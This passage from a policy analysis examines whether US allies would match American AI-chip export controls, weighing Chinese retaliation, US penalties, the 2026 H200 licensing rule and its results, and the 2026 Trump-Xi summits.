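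| Term | Starting value | Government matches if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | $200 million | No change is enough |
| Chance of Chinese retaliation | 30 percent | Below 15 percent |
| Chance of US penalties | 20 percent | Above 40 percent |
| Security benefit | $200 million | Above $500 million |

Compensating operators for every lost customer would not be enough, because matching would still cost 400. Washington could get the ally to match by doubling the chance of penalties, but the ally would be acting out of fear and might enforce its law half-heartedly.

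Smaller changes can work in combination. If several allies acted together, China would have to punish several trading partners at once, and the chance of retaliation against each might fall to 20 percent. Suppose BIS also exempted these countries from section 744.24, saving operators in each country $150 million a year in delays and lost contracts. Matching would then cost 200 + 400 − 200 − 150 = 250, slightly less than refusing.

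If section 744.24, which is already in force, stops half of the rentals, a matching law costs the ally only 100 in lost sales but also adds only 100 in security. The gap between matching and refusing therefore stays at 300. With these numbers, the decision depends mostly on whether the government fears China or the United States more.

### Chinese retaliation

China has answered chip controls with controls on minerals. In July 2023, a few days after the Netherlands published its equipment rule, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In December 2024, one day after BIS tightened its equipment and memory controls, China banned exports of both metals and of antimony to the United States. It suspended that ban in November 2025 and has extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending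 part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

The most relevant case involving an ally is Nexperia. After the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned company's major decisions in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of its chips. Carmakers in several countries soon warned of shortages, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. That order covered a single company, while a headquarters test would apply to every Chinese-owned company in the country.

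Japan has faced the heaviest pressure in 2026. In January China restricted exports of dual-use goods to Japan without specifying the items. Experts thought the restrictions might cover rare earths (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*). China named Japanese companies and institutes in February. In June it added 20 more entities to its control list and put another 20 on a watch list (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026, *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list*). Chinese trade data later showed that exports of several critical minerals to Japan had stalled (Japan Today, *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*). By October Japan had reportedly asked the United States to help persuade China to relax the restrictions because Japan risked a shortage of yttrium.

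China's stated reason for these measures was Japanese "remilitarization" (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026), and the dispute began over Taiwan. The measures therefore show how much China can hurt Japan, but not that a chip control would provoke the same response. Japan's 2023 equipment controls did not provoke one, but in September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. Japan still has no general control on servicing.

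The $2,000 million in the example is a plausible figure. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile defence system, China cut group tourism and closed many stores owned by the Korean company Lotte. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that this cost South Korea about $7.5 billion in 2017, or 0.5 percent of its GDP, and cost China about 0.01 percent of its own GDP.

So far China has directed its anger over the remote-access rule at Washington. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, depending on what the United States does next. These complaints mention Malaysia and Singapore only as places where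 the rule applies. A government that passed its own version could draw China's anger too.

### Data centers and American penalties

Many allies want to build far more data centers. In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's capacity within five to seven years. That October, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.

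These plans make governments want customers, including Chinese ones, but also make the governments more dependent on American chips. Which matters more depends on who the customers are. A South Korean site that serves Samsung and Hyundai loses little by turning away a Chinese company, and could lose a great deal if BIS restricted its supply of chips. A site in Johor whose only tenant is Chinese faces a much harder choice, because turning that tenant away would leave it with no customers.

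Allies also have to guess whether BIS would carry out its threats against countries that tolerate evasion. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ChinaTalk's analysis of the equipment bill, doubts that Washington would cut allied companies off from American technology or seize their assets. It cites the Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982, when West European governments ordered their companies to keep working and the Reagan administration withdrew its sanctions within months.

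ChinaTalk argues that allies have less reason to resist now than they did over the pipeline. European leaders considered the pipeline important to their national energy supply, while the equipment controls mainly threaten the income of a few companies. ChinaTalk also notes that these alliances have survived American threats to annex Greenland and leave NATO. It is reasonable to expect the alliances to survive this dispute too, but those threats may also have made allies less willing to do Washington a favour.

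### How allies judge the threat

Several allies describe China much as Washington does. Japan's National Security Strategy of December 2022 calls China's conduct the "greatest strategic challenge" Japan has faced. In 2023 the head of the Dutch intelligence service called China the biggest threat to the country's economic security. Malaysia's government takes a very different view, and in 2024 Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim complained about "China-phobia" in the West.

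Even the harsher assessments of China concern its armed forces, espionage and economic pressure. They do not establish whether a chatbot company that rents 400 chips in Osaka is dangerous. A government can accept these assessments and still see much more value in keeping lithography machines out of Chinese chip factories than in questioning cloud customers.

Some of the benefit of a country's export controls goes to other countries. If a Japanese control slowed Chinese military AI, the United States, Taiwan and Australia would gain too, while Japan would bear most of any retaliation. Each ally therefore has a reason to hope another will act first.

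### The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China

While asking allies to be stricter, the United States has made it easier to sell some AI chips to China. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that took effect on 15 January, BIS reviews certain applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900, are under the TPP limit, while the B200 exceeds it at 36,000.

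The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make comparable or better chips for them.
- Total sales of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has sold for use in the United States.
- The chips must not go to military or weapons users, in person or remotely, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent this.
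- If the buyer rents out computing power, it must not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment in the United States.

IFP, a Washington think tank, doubts that exporters could honestly meet the first condition in 2026. It argues that all the leading American AI chips use the same scarce manufacturing inputs, so making new H200s for China would very likely displace other chips.

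The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before it can send them to China. On 14 January President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on these imports. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) describes the combination as effectively a 25 percent export fee.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so Tencent has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than for the same chips in Osaka. BIS may have reasons for this, since its China policy comes with testing, a volume limit and the tariff. But if BIS asked Japan to restrict Tencent in Osaka, a Japanese official could fairly ask it to explain the difference.

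#### What has happened since

IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a think tank brief, estimated the volume limit at 890,000 chips. It calculated that exporting that many would increase China's total processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 level.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) says that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Some of the approved chips were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, though that listing does not by itself ban exports to them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) adds that the records date from 11 May and describe the chips as approved but not shipped.

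In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Deliveries were delayed partly because China chose to require its own import licences. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the first deliveries came in August, and most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

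Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter and had no plans to send more, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large imports. At roughly $27,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000, so if the Hong Kong figure is right, Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of the chips waiting there as sales.

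BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the rule. For now the policy allows large sales, but neither Nvidia nor the Chinese government is letting them go ahead.

### Whether these sales weaken the request to allies

In July 2025, the US administration said it would approve sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip much weaker than the company's best, in exchange for easier access to Chinese rare earths. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies warned that this would hurt American credibility with Japan and the Netherlands, which the United States had asked to match its controls on national security grounds. According to Export Compliance Daily, Kaushik said the national security argument might no longer work if Washington could drop a control whenever China offered better trade terms.

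Kaushik's argument is even stronger for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. An ally that refuses a Chinese customer achieves less if the customer can buy good chips from Nvidia. In the worked example, if American sales cut the security benefit of matching from 200 to 100, the ally would match only if the chance of US penalties exceeded about 47 percent, rather than 40 percent. The ally also risks suffering retaliation for copying a control that Washington later drops.

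Others see a wider problem of inconsistency. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a policy memo, raises the questions of what end state the controls are meant to achieve and how anyone would measure success. Burnham (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says BIS acknowledged in May that suspending the AI Diffusion Rule had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence for over a year. BIS maintains that the headquarters test applied throughout. An ally could not easily have matched a rule whose status was in dispute in Washington.

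The administration first replies that the chips it allows China to buy are not the best. White House AI adviser David Sacks and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that the H20 was not state of the art and that China might already have equivalents. This argument is weaker for the H200, which CNAS considers a significant step up from the chips China can get at home.

Officials also point to the policy's conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says that case-by-case review is available only to applicants who meet security requirements. Kessler said in January that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and the White House's top technology adviser also defended the policy in testimony to Congress that month. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over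 Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, called the policy the "wrong path" at a separate hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

A third defence is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. ITIF, a think tank, supports the sales but opposes the 25 percent fee. Its *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers and pay for American research. China's limits on H200 imports suggest that its government worries that the argument is right. But the argument is awkward in talks with allies, because ASML and Tokyo Electron could use it to defend their own sales to China.

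The administration can fairly say that it is asking allies to require licences, not to refuse every sale. A government that adopted the same thresholds and then approved some H200-class exports would be doing what BIS does. The inconsistency is more serious for equipment, because the MATCH Act would have allies refuse most sales to China.

### The 2026 summits with China

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings led to a Board of Trade, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of trade and an extension of the US-China trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The presidents also agreed to communicate better about AI risks, through what CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*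 calls a safety channel.

The summits did not settle the dispute over chip controls. Section 744.24 took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip restrictions to test the truce.

The truce protects the United States better than it protects its allies. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers, but as of October it was still restricting exports to Japan. If Japan matched section 744.24 and China retaliated, Japan would have no comparable truce.

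Nothing public suggests that Washington has offered to trade away section 744.24, but it did link the H20 chip to rare earths. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The truce expires nine days before BIS stops accepting comments on the rule, so an ally has good reason to wait until late January to start drafting a matching law.
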